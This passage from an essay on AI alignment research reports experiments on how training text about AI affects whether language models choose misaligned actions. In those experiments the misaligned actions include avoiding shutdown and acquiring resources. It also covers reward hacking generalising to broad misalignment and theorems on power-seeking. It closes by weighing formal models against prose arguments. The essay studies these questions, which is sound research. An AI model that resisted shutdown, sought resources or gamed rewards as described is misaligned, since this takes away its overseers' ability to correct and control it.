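They then gave the models 4,174 invented situations, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action was one that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Some of the added documents described situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions, but none covered the rest. This is how often the models chose the misaligned action:

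| Training text | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in models' training data clearly affected their answers, but these results are weak evidence that alignment researchers caused the problem. The filter removed both science fiction about evil robots and technical papers, so the experiment doesn't show how much either contributed. Adding documents about misaligned AI had only a small effect, which didn't extend to the other questions. After standard assistant training, the model trained on those documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text, though some models trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining did stay worse. Kutasov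 and colleagues, too, mainly suspected science fiction.

The results also do not suggest that researchers should stop describing dangers. In many of the documents about aligned AI, the AI considers a harmful action and rejects it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without such examples may not have learned what is wrong with the harmful option.

Associations between ideas may matter more than the amount of bad news. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that was misaligned in one area had become misaligned more broadly. When they trained on documents that separated reward hacking from bad behaviour, the broader misalignment disappeared. Writers who treat every exploit as the first sign of a takeover could be strengthening the association between the two, though nobody has measured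 this effect.

This makes it harder to use recent failures as a test of the old theories. If a language model resists shutdown, it may have worked out that staying on would help it finish its task, as Omohundro predicted. Or it may be repeating what its training text said about how AIs behave. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing a model trained without the prediction, and the filtered models are a first attempt at this. They still chose the misaligned action in 22% to 31% of cases, so removing most of the text did not remove the behaviour. But each question had only two options, so some of these choices may have been guesses.

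### What the models gave their critics

Krugman defends formal models, although he describes how they pushed aside a useful idea. He says that the argument for building many factories at once sounds necessarily true when made in words, whereas the model shows only that it might be true. In the numerical example, a factory that would fail alone can succeed as part of a coordinated effort only if modern wages are between 1.25 and 1.5 times traditional ones. Below that range, one factory can succeed alone, and above it, even a coordinated effort fails. With these conditions spelled out, anyone applying the theory to a real country knows what to measure.

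The theorems about power-seeking also made a weakness in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments easier to find. Once Turner and colleagues had specified what counted as a state and how they counted reward functions, Thorstad could reverse the result with an invented case, Dreamland. That weakness would have been much harder to find in the prose versions, where nobody had to say whether being switched off in the kitchen and being switched off in the hall were different outcomes.

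Writers who avoided mathematics also had blind spots. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote in prose, and they did not foresee that training a model to write insecure code could make it praise the enslavement of humanity. The 2022 essay *Simulators* gave a better account of personas without using a formal model of an agent, but by then there were working language models to study. Krugman argues that people who claim to do without models usually rely on metaphors, which are models with unstated assumptions.

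Agre would be wary of this defence, since his colleagues dismissed him with a question much like "where is your model?" He still wanted researchers to do technical work, but also to ask what confusion in the field had caused its failures. MIRI's researchers did much the same when they asked why AIXI, the most complete definition of an intelligent agent, could not represent the agent's own destruction.
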